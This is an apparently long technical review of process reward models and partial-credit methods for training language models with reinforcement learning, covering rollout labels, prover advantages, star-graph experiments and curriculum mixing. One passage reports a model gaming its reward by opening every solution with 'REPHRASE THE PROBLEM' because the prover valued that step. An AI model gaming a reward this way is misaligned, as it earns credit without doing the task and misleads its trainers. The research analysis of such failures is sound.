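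Xie and colleagues first discounted rollouts that had explicitly corrected the step being labeled. They then trained a PRM and replaced any label that differed too much from the PRM's score, repeating this over several rounds. In one example, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. A PRM trained on the raw rollout labels gave that step 40 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 89.

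The next table shows how these methods affected the two halves of the test on OlympiadBench.

| Training labels | First mistakes found | Flawless solutions accepted | Average F1, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, rollouts | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger set after consensus filtering | 55.7% | 85.5% | 73.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, rollouts | 12.6% | 60.1% | 30.4 |
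| Xie and colleagues, after denoising | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
| *SCAN*, after denoising | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |

Both denoising methods caught up with PRM800K on average F1, and *SCAN* used only 197,000 solutions, labelled by models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. This is a success for rollout labels, but the improvement on OlympiadBench came from catching more mistakes. The method from Xie and colleagues nearly tripled the share of mistakes found but accepted almost the same share of flawless solutions as before. The PRM from *SCAN* still rejected more than half of the flawless solutions. Its step labels came only from questions that the completer solved reasonably often, so zero labels from questions the completer never solved can't be the only reason that rollout-trained PRMs reject correct work.

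Of these methods, only consensus filtering brought acceptance close to the level of PRM800K. Much of the improvement probably came from the 72-billion-parameter judge, which can recognise a correct step without finishing the solution. *SCAN* similarly describes such filtering as a way to pass a large model's ability to detect errors on to a smaller one.

The filter does not restore partial credit on questions the model never solves, though. If every rollout fails, the labels place the first mistake in step 1. The judge agrees only if step 1 is wrong, so the filter discards every solution whose first step is correct. In the divisibility example, the first three steps are correct, so the filter would discard the solution along with the judge's correct assessment of those steps.

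### Likelihoods in place of rollouts

A count of successes can't register an improvement from one chance in a billion to one in a million, but a language model's own probabilities can. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, used those probabilities to label steps without any rollouts from intermediate steps. In the simpler of their two methods, a model reads the question $q$ and the first $i$ steps, and calculates how likely it would be to write the correct answer $a^*$ immediately afterwards. The score for step $i$ is the change in log-probability since the start:

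$$\text{IG}_i = \log p(a^* \mid q, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i) - \log p(a^* \mid q)$$

If the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the score is $\log 1000$, about 6.9. Eight rollouts would almost certainly all fail both before and after the rise. The answer key therefore provides more information here than in Math-Shepherd, which uses it only to check finished rollouts.

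The second method compares the most probable correct answer with the most probable wrong one, using answers from the model's earlier attempts. On a never-solved question, none of those answers is correct, so someone would have to add the correct answer from the answer key. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 70.1 with the simpler method and 73.2 with the second. In the same evaluation, Zhang and colleagues' released PRM scored 75.0 and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 41.1. Royer and colleagues used a different base model, so the labels alone may not explain these differences.

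These results are promising, but they don't establish that the scores are reliable on never-solved tasks. Royer and colleagues did not use their PRMs for reinforcement learning, and they chose the cut-off between good and bad steps to make the labels agree with whether the final answers were correct. They also saw the simpler score rise steadily during a wrong solution. The opposite error is also possible. In the divisibility example, each correct count brings the weak model closer to its habitual answer, 701, but may do little to bring it closer to the right answer, 767. The second method would then mark the correct steps as bad.

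## Process advantage verifiers, with rollouts from a different model

When a model never solves a problem, another model may still be able to finish some of its attempts correctly. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, the prover, reaches the right answer. They call a PRM trained to predict these changes a process advantage verifier (PAV). They also report that models trained with a PAV solved problems that 256 ordinary attempts had missed. If the partial credit on those problems was responsible, this would be the strongest evidence that rollout labels can help a model learn to solve problems on which it had never succeeded.

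### Rewarding progress

Let $h_t$ be the prefix that ends with step $t$, and let $V_\mu(h_t)$ be its value for the prover $\mu$. The reward for step $t$ is the prover's step advantage:

$$A_\mu(t) = V_\mu(h_t) - V_\mu(h_{t-1})$$

If the prover succeeds in 30% of its rollouts before the step and 50% after it, the step's score is 0.2. Math-Shepherd's soft label would be 0.5, which includes the 0.3 already reached before the step. When a search has to discard some prefixes, ranking them by the soft label can make it discard the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a step that lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.55 ranks above one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50.

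Setlur and colleagues add these advantages to the usual objective for the model being trained, $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha \sum_t \mathbb{E}[A_\mu(t)]$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's opinion. In the resulting update, each step counts in proportion to its "effective reward":

$$V_\pi(h_t) + \alpha A_\mu(t)$$

On a task the model has never solved, the first term is zero or close to it, so the model has to learn almost entirely from the second term.

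Each step gets credit only for its own progress. In the more usual sum of rewards from each step to the end of the solution, the intermediate values cancel:

$$A_\mu(t) + A_\mu(t+1) + \dots + A_\mu(T) = R - V_\mu(h_{t-1})$$

The last term is the same whichever step the model writes next, so on average it has no effect on the update, which then depends only on the outcome reward and not on the prover. Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by scoring steps at fixed prefixes that the previous version of the model wrote.

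The same sum explains a result by Jia and colleagues, who proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas its values can mislead. A model that maximises total progress also maximises its success rate, because the two differ only by a constant. This holds even if the prover never succeeds. Its advantages then stay at zero until the model writes the right answer, when they jump to 1, so the process reward is the same as the outcome reward. The theorem is about which model scores highest, and doesn't guarantee that a model with a success rate of zero can improve.

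### The model as its own prover

The obvious prover is the model itself, as in Math-Shepherd's rollouts when one model does both jobs. The effective reward is then

$$V_\pi(h_t) + \alpha\big[V_\pi(h_t) - V_\pi(h_{t-1})\big] = (1+\alpha)\,V_\pi(h_t) - \alpha V_\pi(h_{t-1})$$

Again, the last term doesn't depend on the next step, so it adds nothing to the expected update. The expected update is the one from outcome rewards, multiplied by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$ it is six times as large, but if the update from outcome rewards is zero, this one is zero too.

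A model's own advantages can still make training less noisy. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates them from fresh rollouts at each intermediate prefix, and uses the rollouts only for this purpose. If a rollout solves a hard problem, the steps before it get more credit, but the model does not train on the successful ending.

When the model almost never succeeds, its advantages also become too small to measure. The values of the prefixes it generates average to its success rate $p$, so the average absolute difference between two of them is at most $2p$. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, this average is at most two in a million.

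### Too weak and too strong

A different prover helps only if the quality of a step affects the prover's chance of success. The paper illustrates this with the equations $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$. A good step is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives $x = 1$. A bad step is to claim that $10x + 9y = 25$. The success rates below are invented to show the pattern.

| Prover | Before the step | After the good step | After the bad step | Advantage of good step | Advantage of bad step |
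|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 40% | 80% | 10% | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Too strong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The strong prover ignores the bad step and solves the equations from scratch. Setlur and colleagues tried to make such provers useful by giving each success less credit the more steps the prover took, hoping that a good step would shorten its work. Training a 2-billion-parameter model with a 9-billion-parameter prover and this discount still worked less well than using a 2-billion-parameter prover without it. They explain that a strong prover tends to start again whatever prefix it is given, so it takes about as many steps from a bad prefix as from a good one.

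Rewarding the strong prover's values instead of its advantages had a worse effect. The model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because the prover had a high chance of success after that step. In one example, the model then wrote the right formula for choosing 4 committee members out of 25 but gave the answer as 104,005 instead of 12,650. Advantages don't reward restating the problem, because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success.

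They also varied the prover's strength in a toy task, where a small network writes ten tokens and succeeds if they contain a hidden sequence of five. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy within a thousand training iterations, compared with more than ten thousand using outcome rewards alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave advantages near zero and didn't help. The provers were simple programs that favoured the next token of the hidden sequence, so they had the answer built in. The experiment shows that a good prover can speed up training, but not how to get one for a problem that nobody has solved.

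### A guarantee that fails at zero

Setlur and colleagues also give a theorem about which provers help. It puts a lower bound, with two parts, on the improvement from one small update. The first part is the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the model might write, which is large if the prover distinguishes between those steps. The second is the average product of the prover's advantages and the model's own, which is large if the two agree.

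Taken literally, the first part would guarantee progress on a task that the model almost never solves, as long as the prover can distinguish its steps. This can't be right for a single small update. Making a good first step more likely barely raises the success rate of a model that nearly always fails afterwards. The printed proof appears to lose a minus sign where it compares the prover's average advantage before and after the update. For the same kind of update with learning rate $\eta$, a direct calculation gives an improvement of approximately

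$$\eta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A_\pi(t)^2 + \alpha\, A_\pi(t)\, A_\mu(t)\big]$$

Both terms contain the model's own advantages $A_\pi$, so the immediate gain disappears along with them.

The prover can still help, because its rewards change which steps the model writes, and a model that reliably writes a good opening may later learn to finish the solution. But the gain has to come over many updates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

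### The best of K attempts

For a weak model, Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover made from the model itself. It samples $K$ solutions and succeeds if any of them is right, assuming that something can pick out the right one. If the model succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K \le Kp$$

The upper bound follows in the same way as the earlier one for rollout labels. The next table shows how far apart, in percentage points, a good and a bad step are for different values of $K$. With $K = 1$, the prover is the model itself.

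| Model's value after the good step | After the bad step | Gap, K = 1 | Gap, K = 4 | Gap, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20 | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0064 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, four attempts double the gap, but 32 attempts nearly close it because the prover almost always succeeds from either step. This matches the paper's experiments with beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring prefixes. For a 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover.

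In the second row the gap grows in proportion to $K$, but this mostly scales the update without changing its direction. When $p$ is tiny, the prover's value and advantage are both almost exactly $K$ times the model's own. The calculation for a model acting as its own prover then applies with $\alpha K$ in place of $\alpha$, so the expected update is close to the outcome update multiplied by $1 + \alpha K$. The paper proves that best-of-K increases the variance of the advantages by a factor of about $K^2$ for a weak model, but this only amplifies differences already present in the model's own success rates.

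Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the model's own value at each prefix and applied the best-of-K formula to its predictions, rather than running best-of-K rollouts. Any information in the best-of-K rewards therefore came from the same single rollouts, plus whatever the network had generalised from other problems. If every rollout from a prefix has failed, applying the formula to the observed success rate gives zero for any $K$.

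### Reinforcement learning with a fixed prover

For their main training runs, Setlur and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on MATH, then on its own correct solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning with the PAV. The candidate provers were these two models after the first round of fine-tuning. The PAVs all started from the 9-billion-parameter model and were trained on more than 300,000 prefixes, each labelled with 20 rollouts, or about 6 million rollouts per dataset.

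Over three runs each, the smaller model averaged 25.8% accuracy on 500 test problems and the larger one 55.7%. Both were 6 or 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone. With PAVs, the smaller model also matched the final accuracy of its outcome-only runs in about a sixth of the training iterations, and the larger one did so in about a fifth. Earlier attempts to use PRMs in reinforcement learning had gained only one or two points.

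The smaller prover worked best for both models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, this prover was an earlier version of itself, from before it trained on its own correct solutions. The paper argues that a prover identical to the model adds nothing in expectation, and this one was nearly identical at the start. Some of the benefit may have come from the PAV, which was several times larger than the model it was scoring and could give steadier credit than a single right or wrong answer. The prover also stayed fixed while the model trained, so the two became less alike.

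### The problems that 256 attempts missed

The evidence for the claim about hard problems is a single plot and a few sentences. Setlur and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 256 attempts at each test problem before reinforcement learning, and picked out the problems it never solved. They then counted how many of these the models solved after reinforcement learning. The model trained with a PAV solved substantially more than the one trained with outcome rewards, with as few as 16 or 32 attempts.

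Neither version of the paper gives the number of hard problems or an exact success rate. The conference version, by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), says that the problems came from the same 500-problem test set. The plot's scale is marked only up to 15%, so more than four fifths of the hard problems probably remained unsolved even with the PAV.

The only control in this comparison is the model trained with outcome rewards. It is a weak control for this purpose, because Setlur and colleagues found that with 64 or more attempts it solved fewer test problems than the fine-tuned model it came from. They suspect that training with outcome rewards made its solutions less varied. A fairer comparison would also have given the original fine-tuned model a new set of attempts at the hard problems, since it may have failed the first 256 by chance.

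However, luck probably doesn't explain the results at small budgets. Suppose the original model still fails half of the test problems after 256 attempts, and each doubling solves another 5% of the whole set. Another 256 attempts would then solve 10% of the hard problems by chance, but another 32 would solve less than 2%. So the advantage at 16 or 32 attempts is likely to be real, although its size is hard to judge without the exact figures.

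The plot's caption also differs from the text on how the PAV-trained model found its solutions. The caption describes sampling a number of complete solutions from each model, while the text describes combining the PAV-trained model with beam search. If the text is right, the verifier was also choosing steps while the model worked on the hard problems, so what the model learned in training can't account for all the extra successes.

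More important for the zero-success problem, these were test problems, so the prover produced no training labels on them and the model did not train on its failed attempts at them. The successes must have come from generalisation, as the model became better at mathematics by learning from other problems, perhaps with help from a verifier that had also learned from other problems. A model can get past zero on a particular problem this way, but that doesn't show that rollouts can find partial credit in attempts at a problem that neither the model nor the prover has solved.

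If the plot shows the 2-billion-parameter model, as seems likely, the prover couldn't have supplied much credit on these problems anyway. The best prover for that model was the same fine-tuned model that had failed all 256 attempts. The prefix bound described earlier would have applied to rollouts from the middle of its own solutions, so nearly all of those rollouts would have failed.

The training set may have contained similarly hard problems, but the labelling procedure would have produced little training data from them. Setlur and colleagues first looked for high-value prefixes, then took failed rollouts from those prefixes and searched for the first step at which the value fell to zero. They kept the prefixes up to that step. A problem that the prover never solves has no high-value prefix, so this procedure would leave it out, much as OmegaPRM's filter does.

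During reinforcement learning, the PAV could still score attempts at a problem the prover had never solved, using what it had learned from other problems. Those scores might be informative, and might even account for part of the gain. A direct test would be to train one model with PAV scores on every problem, and another with the scores switched off on the problems the prover had never solved. If the first model solved more of those problems, partial credit from the verifier would have helped on problems where rollouts could not.

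### Help from a weaker prover

Setlur and colleagues dispute that using a prover that succeeds where the model fails amounts to stronger supervision from outside. In their experiments, the 2-billion-parameter prover trained the 9-billion-parameter model better than a 9-billion-parameter prover did. In beam search, a 27-billion-parameter model also did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one of its own size. They add that the method isn't imitation, because the model never copies the prover's solutions. In the training runs, the model overtook the prover within a few updates and kept improving.

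These are good arguments that a prover need not be better at math overall, but it must still sometimes succeed on the problem at hand. A "weaker" prover has lower average accuracy over many problems, but it may still solve some that a better model doesn't. If the prover's value is zero at every prefix the model writes, every advantage is also zero, however well the two complement each other on other problems.

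On the divisibility problem, a weak prover could be useful if it complemented the original model. Suppose a smaller model often makes arithmetic errors but, unlike the original model, adds back the 33 overlapping numbers. It might solve the problem 10% of the time from the start, 20% once the multiples of 6 are counted, 35% after the multiples of 10 and 50% after the overlap. After the original model's wrong final step, the smaller model's success rate would be near zero. The three correct steps would receive credits of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, and the mistake would receive about -0.50. This is nearly the pattern a human labeller would give, even though the prover solves the whole problem only 10% of the time.

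The new information in those rewards is that the overlap has to be added back. The smaller model, which is the prover, has this information and the larger one doesn't, so the supervision comes from outside the larger model even though the prover is weaker by most measures. The answer key also contributes, as it does to all rollout labels.

The rewards also transfer very little of the prover's knowledge. They indicate that the larger model's last step was bad, but they don't contain the correct step. As with human step labels, a correct step earns no reward if the model never generates it. Setlur and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which a model copies a guide's completions. Copying is better in this respect because it transfers the correct step.

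A successful prover may not be enough either. Prakash and Buvanesh used provers with success rates of about 65% and 85% on a graph-search task that their model never solved, and training still failed. Setlur and colleagues say they have no automatic way to design a good prover for a model that keeps changing, and suggest that training the prover and the model together might help.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a later method that rewards progress over longer stretches of reasoning, each a whole attempt within one response. The prover can be another model, or the same model asked to answer once its reasoning has stopped. Using the same model needs no outside help, but it brings back the original difficulty on a task the model has never solved, because no stretch can earn credit until the model reaches the right answer from some point in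 its own reasoning.

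## A graph-search task that the model never solves

The claim in *Rewarding Progress* about hard problems concerned test problems, which the model never trained on. In a more direct experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh trained a small model on a task it had never solved, with two methods that use rollouts to credit individual steps. Neither method produced a single success.

### Finding a path through a star

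Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in 2024. A star graph has a centre from which several branches of equal length lead outwards without meeting. The model gets a jumbled list of connections, the number of the centre and the number of one leaf (the last node of a branch), and it has to write out the path from the centre to that leaf. A sample prompt from the paper lists six connections:

81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81, 124–199

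The centre is 97 and the leaf is 252. Putting the connections in order gives three branches:

- 97 → 124 → 199
- 97 → 285 → 182
- 97 → 81 → 252

The answer is therefore 97, 81, 252. The model can write out its reasoning first, but the reward depends only on the final path and is 0 if any node is wrong.

The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, counting the centre, which makes 90 connections. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that only one path leads from the leaf back to the centre, so a solver can easily find the answer by following that path and reversing it. Even without this trick, a model that could follow a branch reliably would succeed one time in ten by choosing a branch at random. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model in the experiment, did far worse, so it probably also made mistakes further along the branches. Some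 failed attempts must have been better than others, so this is a reasonable place to look for partial credit.

Each run used four H100 GPUs and stopped after 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, whichever came first. Rollouts made each iteration about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh let the two rollout methods train for about five times as long.

The baseline trained on outcome rewards alone used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It earned no reward throughout training. With a batch size of 32, a run of 1,000 iterations includes at least 32,000 attempts. If all of them fail, the average success rate is below about 0.01% at 95% confidence, which is much stronger evidence than eight failures on one problem.

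### Rollouts with no successes to count

*VinePPO*, introduced earlier, estimates step advantages from the model's own rollouts. Its default is nine rollouts per prefix, whereas Prakash and Buvanesh used three.

In each update, their version of progress rewards gives every token in step $t$ the weight

$$(R - \bar{R}) + 5\,\big[V_\mu(h_t) - V_\mu(h_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's outcome reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the five attempts in its group, and the prover $\mu$ is the best of four attempts by the starting model. The starting model's value was estimated directly, again from three rollouts per prefix, rather than predicted by a trained network.

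No rollout by the model or the prover succeeded, so every step advantage was 0 − 0 = 0. The outcome part of the progress reward was also zero. Both methods ended with a success rate of zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh found this surprising because they thought these methods were designed for such conditions. But as explained earlier, a model's rollouts from its own prefixes succeed about as rarely as its ordinary attempts. They also gave *VinePPO* more rollouts per prefix, but this didn't help.

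The training objective also included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which has no effect until the model has drifted. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows the effect of such a penalty on 190 math problems, each of which a small model had either failed or solved in all 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the updates.

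A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the zeros, because every method learned the task on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. *VinePPO* needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, although each iteration took longer. Crediting individual steps therefore helped when some rollouts succeeded.

Another method in the comparison, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains a model to get at least one of several attempts right, which is meant to make its attempts more varied. It penalises failures even when every attempt fails, so it still updated the model. With a weak drift penalty, the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

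### Provers that could solve the task

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried progress rewards with provers that could already solve many of the hard graphs. They trained one with Dr. GRPO on graphs with five branches of five nodes, and it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. They trained the other on an equal mixture of those smaller graphs and the hard ones, and it solved about 85%. Each prover used the best of four attempts by its trained model.

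About 50% of the step advantages were now non-zero with the first prover and about 60% with the second, but training still failed. In both runs, the model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the context window.

A non-zero signal was therefore not sufficient. But these advantages may not have separated good steps from bad ones, because three rollouts give a very noisy estimate. Suppose a step has no effect on the trained model behind the prover, which succeeds with probability $v$ both before and after it. The chance that the two sets of three rollouts still give different numbers of successes is

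$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\left[\binom{3}{k}\,v^k(1-v)^{3-k}\right]^2$$

This is about 67% when $v$ is 0.65 and about 51% when $v$ is 0.85. If the trained provers also had three rollouts per prefix, chance alone could have produced roughly as many non-zero advantages as the experiment found. The calculation assumes the same success rate on every graph and at every prefix. If a prover always solved some graphs and never solved others, chance would produce fewer non-zero advantages.

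The noise could also be large. Under the best-of-4 formula, one success in three rollouts gives a value of $1-(2/3)^4$, or 80%, and no successes give 0. A drop from one success to none changes the step's weight by $5 \times (-0.8) = -4$. While all the model's attempts fail, the outcome part of the weight is zero, so nothing offsets this change.

Prakash and Buvanesh believe that training failed because the provers were poorly matched to the model. Setlur and colleagues had recommended a prover whose advantages agree with the model's own. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't measure that agreement or try a better-matched prover, so their explanation remains a conjecture. That recommendation is also hard to apply to a task the model never solves, because the model's estimated advantages were all zero and no prover could have agreed with them.

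The provers may instead have been so strong that the model's mistakes barely lowered their success rate. If a model solves each graph 65% of the time, the best of four attempts succeeds 98.5% of the time.

Negative credit is another possible cause. The step advantages in a failed attempt add up to minus the prover's success rate at the start, so the total here is close to −1. Most of the credit therefore makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote, without indicating what would work. Prakash and Buvanesh blame large negative updates for the repeated characters in best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, and something similar may have happened here.

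A short program can check whether a step follows a real connection on the right branch, so it could have helped to choose between these explanations. If the provers had given right steps no more credit than wrong ones, the problem would have been the credit itself. If they had given right steps clearly more credit, the cause would have to be how the model was trained on that credit.

Results from another setting also suggest that credit can be non-zero without being useful. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares ways of rewarding agents that act over several turns. A graded reward spread evenly over the turns raised the average score from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating the credit on particular turns lowered the score to 0.510, no better than the 0.513 from shuffling that credit randomly among the turns.

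These provers already solve most of the hard graphs, so a simpler way to use one is to train on its solutions. In a blog post about the experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) say that fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model helped on this task. They left it out of the comparison because they wanted to study methods that start without any successes.

### Adding easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded with a much simpler method. They went back to Dr. GRPO with outcome rewards alone and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion. The method's success depended on which easier graphs they added.

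| Graphs added to the hard ones | What they require | Hard graphs solved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | No |
| Two branches of five nodes | Following a branch, with only one alternative | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | Almost nothing | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | Following a branch and trying several | Yes |
| All three kinds | All of the above | Yes |

With two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches before answering. That is enough on those graphs but usually not on graphs with ten branches. With branches of two nodes, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. If those two nodes include the centre, as in the worked example, the answer is the two numbers named in the question. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none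 of the hard half.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding all available easier tasks, because it is hard to predict which ones will teach the right behaviour. When they mixed all three kinds of easier task with the hard graphs, the training reward reached 1.0, and the two useless kinds did no lasting harm.

They think the model learned skills on the easier graphs that it also needs for the hard ones, such as following a branch to its end without inventing connections, then going back to the centre and trying the next branch. The first trained prover is good evidence for this, because it solved about 65% of the hard graphs after training only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. At that success rate, about 88% of groups of five attempts contain both a success and a failure, so outcome rewards work normally. The second prover, which had trained on the successful mixture, reached 85%,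 which shows how much including the hard graphs helped.

The initial training signal therefore came from correct answers to easier graphs. The method changes the model until some of its attempts on hard graphs succeed, rather than finding partial credit in the failed ones.

### Related results from 2026

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, used the same task with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and harder graphs, with 25 branches of length 20. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts on each of 50 graphs. When it was trained with outcome rewards alone, its reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps, or about 64,000 attempts at 256 per step, and then began to rise. Its initial success rate must therefore have been tiny rather than zero.

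Learning began much sooner, at around step 50, when GPT-5.2 repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions using text feedback that identified where a submitted path had gone wrong. With the early instructions, the model solved only a few graphs, but that was enough for it to start learning from outcome rewards. The partial information about failures that helped here came from a check of the path and a stronger model's reading of it. Tiwari and colleagues did not test *VinePPO* or progress rewards on this task, so their work doesn't replicate the comparison of rollout methods.

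Theory also supports adding easier examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified language model that is given two chains and a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. The paper proves that if enough training examples start near the end, outcome rewards teach the model to follow the chain one link at a time, and it can then handle longer distances. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

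A random guess in this task is right half the time, so the model often succeeds. But on long chains, success hardly depends on whether the model takes any one step correctly. A model can therefore be stuck even with a high success rate if the outcome gives almost no information about the steps.

Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on problems of that complexity and 96.2% after training on a mixture from 1 to 15. It still reached 91.6% when the training problems went only up to complexity 10. Training only on very simple problems failed, as training only on the easiest star graphs had.

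Less detailed reports from ordinary training runs suggest the same thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that earned a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The fix included an easier task and a gradual increase in difficulty. In *PRISM* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of difficulties steadily improved its pass rate on programming problems it had previously failed in all 16 attempts. However, 16 failures are too few to show that a problem was out of reach, so the model may have been able to solve some of them from the start.

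In a counterexample from mathematics, Qu and colleagues trained a model on a mix of 256 problems that it had failed 128 times out of 128 and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems than it did when trained on them alone, but it soon levelled off at a lower result. Mixing in problems that it solved about 60% of the time worked even less well. They call this ray interference, the tendency of training to keep improving the model on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't.

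They also trained on just one hard and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem was much less harmful, although the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether it was better than no easy problem.

These findings are compatible with the results on star graphs. The same procedure can solve a graph with five branches and one with ten, but two competition problems may share very little. Training on easier tasks seems to help when the model learns something from them that it needs for the hard task, so this remedy is much less certain to work for a research problem that has no smaller version.

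### Untested kinds of partial credit

Prakash and Buvanesh used the rollout counts directly instead of training a PRM, so they did not test whether a PRM could generalise from solved tasks. They could have trained one on rollouts from graphs with five branches of five nodes and used it to score steps on the hard graphs. A language model trained on those smaller graphs solved 65% of the hard ones, so a PRM might well have transferred too.

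The experiment also had no arm with correctness labels. In such an arm, a program could reward each real connection on the path to the leaf, although it would first have to find the steps in the model's written reasoning. Success would have shown that partial credit can start learning on this task and that rollouts were a poor source of it. Failure would have pointed to a more general problem with training on step rewards. Without that arm, the experiment supports a conclusion about rollouts but not about partial credit in general.

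Correctness labels might not work, because the model still has to produce the right steps sometimes. *RLVP* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The agent never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, so it never received the reward for doing so. Every method that relied only on rewards ended at zero. This problem seems less likely on a star graph, where a model that chooses branches at random takes the right first step about one time in ten.

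The experiment also covered only one small model and one artificial task. Prakash and Buvanesh expect larger models to fail in the same way on larger graphs, but they leave open whether the results apply to mathematics or programming. When the model itself produces the rollouts, the arithmetic is the same on any task. The failure with capable provers is much less certain to generalise, because it may have depended on noisy estimates, the choice of provers or the weight of 5 on their advantages.

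## Partial credit from reference solutions, written checks and judges

The rollouts on star graphs gave no credit because a step could earn credit only if a rollout ended in the right answer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop that condition. They compare an attempt with an existing solution, run tests on the attempt, or have a model or a proof checker judge its steps. Any of these can score a failed attempt above zero, but the score is useful only if it helps the model towards a first success.

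### Points along a reference solution

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) start from one worked solution per problem. For mathematics problems, a language model turns the solution into 6 to 12 "reasoning points", which are mostly intermediate results. Another model, the judge, counts how many of these points each attempt reaches.

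Suppose the reference solution to the divisibility problem has five points: 166 multiples of 6, 100 multiples of 10, 33 multiples of both, adding the 33 back, and the answer 767. The weak model's usual attempt, which ends at 701, reaches the first three. Point matching therefore gives the attempt 3 out of 5, whereas rollouts gave every step a 0.

To credit the right part of an attempt, Fu and colleagues cut it into four chunks and have the judge read everything up to the end of each one. If $\phi$ is the number of points reached so far, chunk $c_k$ earns the increase:

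$$r_k = \phi(c_1, \dots, c_k) - \phi(c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

These rewards add up to the number of different points reached, so repeating an earlier result adds nothing. A failed attempt also keeps its credit at the end, unlike with a prover's step advantages.

GRPO can learn from this credit only if the attempts in a group earn different scores. If eight attempts earn 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3 points, the mean is 2.25 and the four attempts with 3 points get positive advantages. Once all eight earn 3 points, every advantage is 3 − 3 = 0 and the update is again zero. Partial credit can therefore take a model up to the first step it never produces, as in the ten-step example with human labels.

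Fu and colleagues also analysed how noisy the updates are, using a simplified model in which an attempt reaches each of $n$ points with probability $p$ once it has the prerequisites. With outcome rewards, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$, which is $10^{-5}$ for ten points with a one-in-ten chance each. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of the ratio, which gives ten billion, as in the earlier calculation. With credit for each segment and points that must be reached in a fixed order, the ratio does not shrink as the chain gets longer.

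### Whether the best policy stays the same

A reward for intermediate points could favour an attempt that reaches nine of ten points and then fails over a correct solution that takes another route and reaches only the final answer. Fu and colleagues address this with "shortcutting". They arrange the points in a graph of prerequisites and count a point as reached if the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. All points are prerequisites of the final answer, so a correct answer earns full credit by any route.

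They use this to prove that the same policies are best under point rewards and outcome rewards. An attempt can earn at most $n$ points, and it earns all $n$ exactly when it reaches the answer. A policy therefore averages $n$ only if it practically always succeeds. The proof assumes that such a policy exists.

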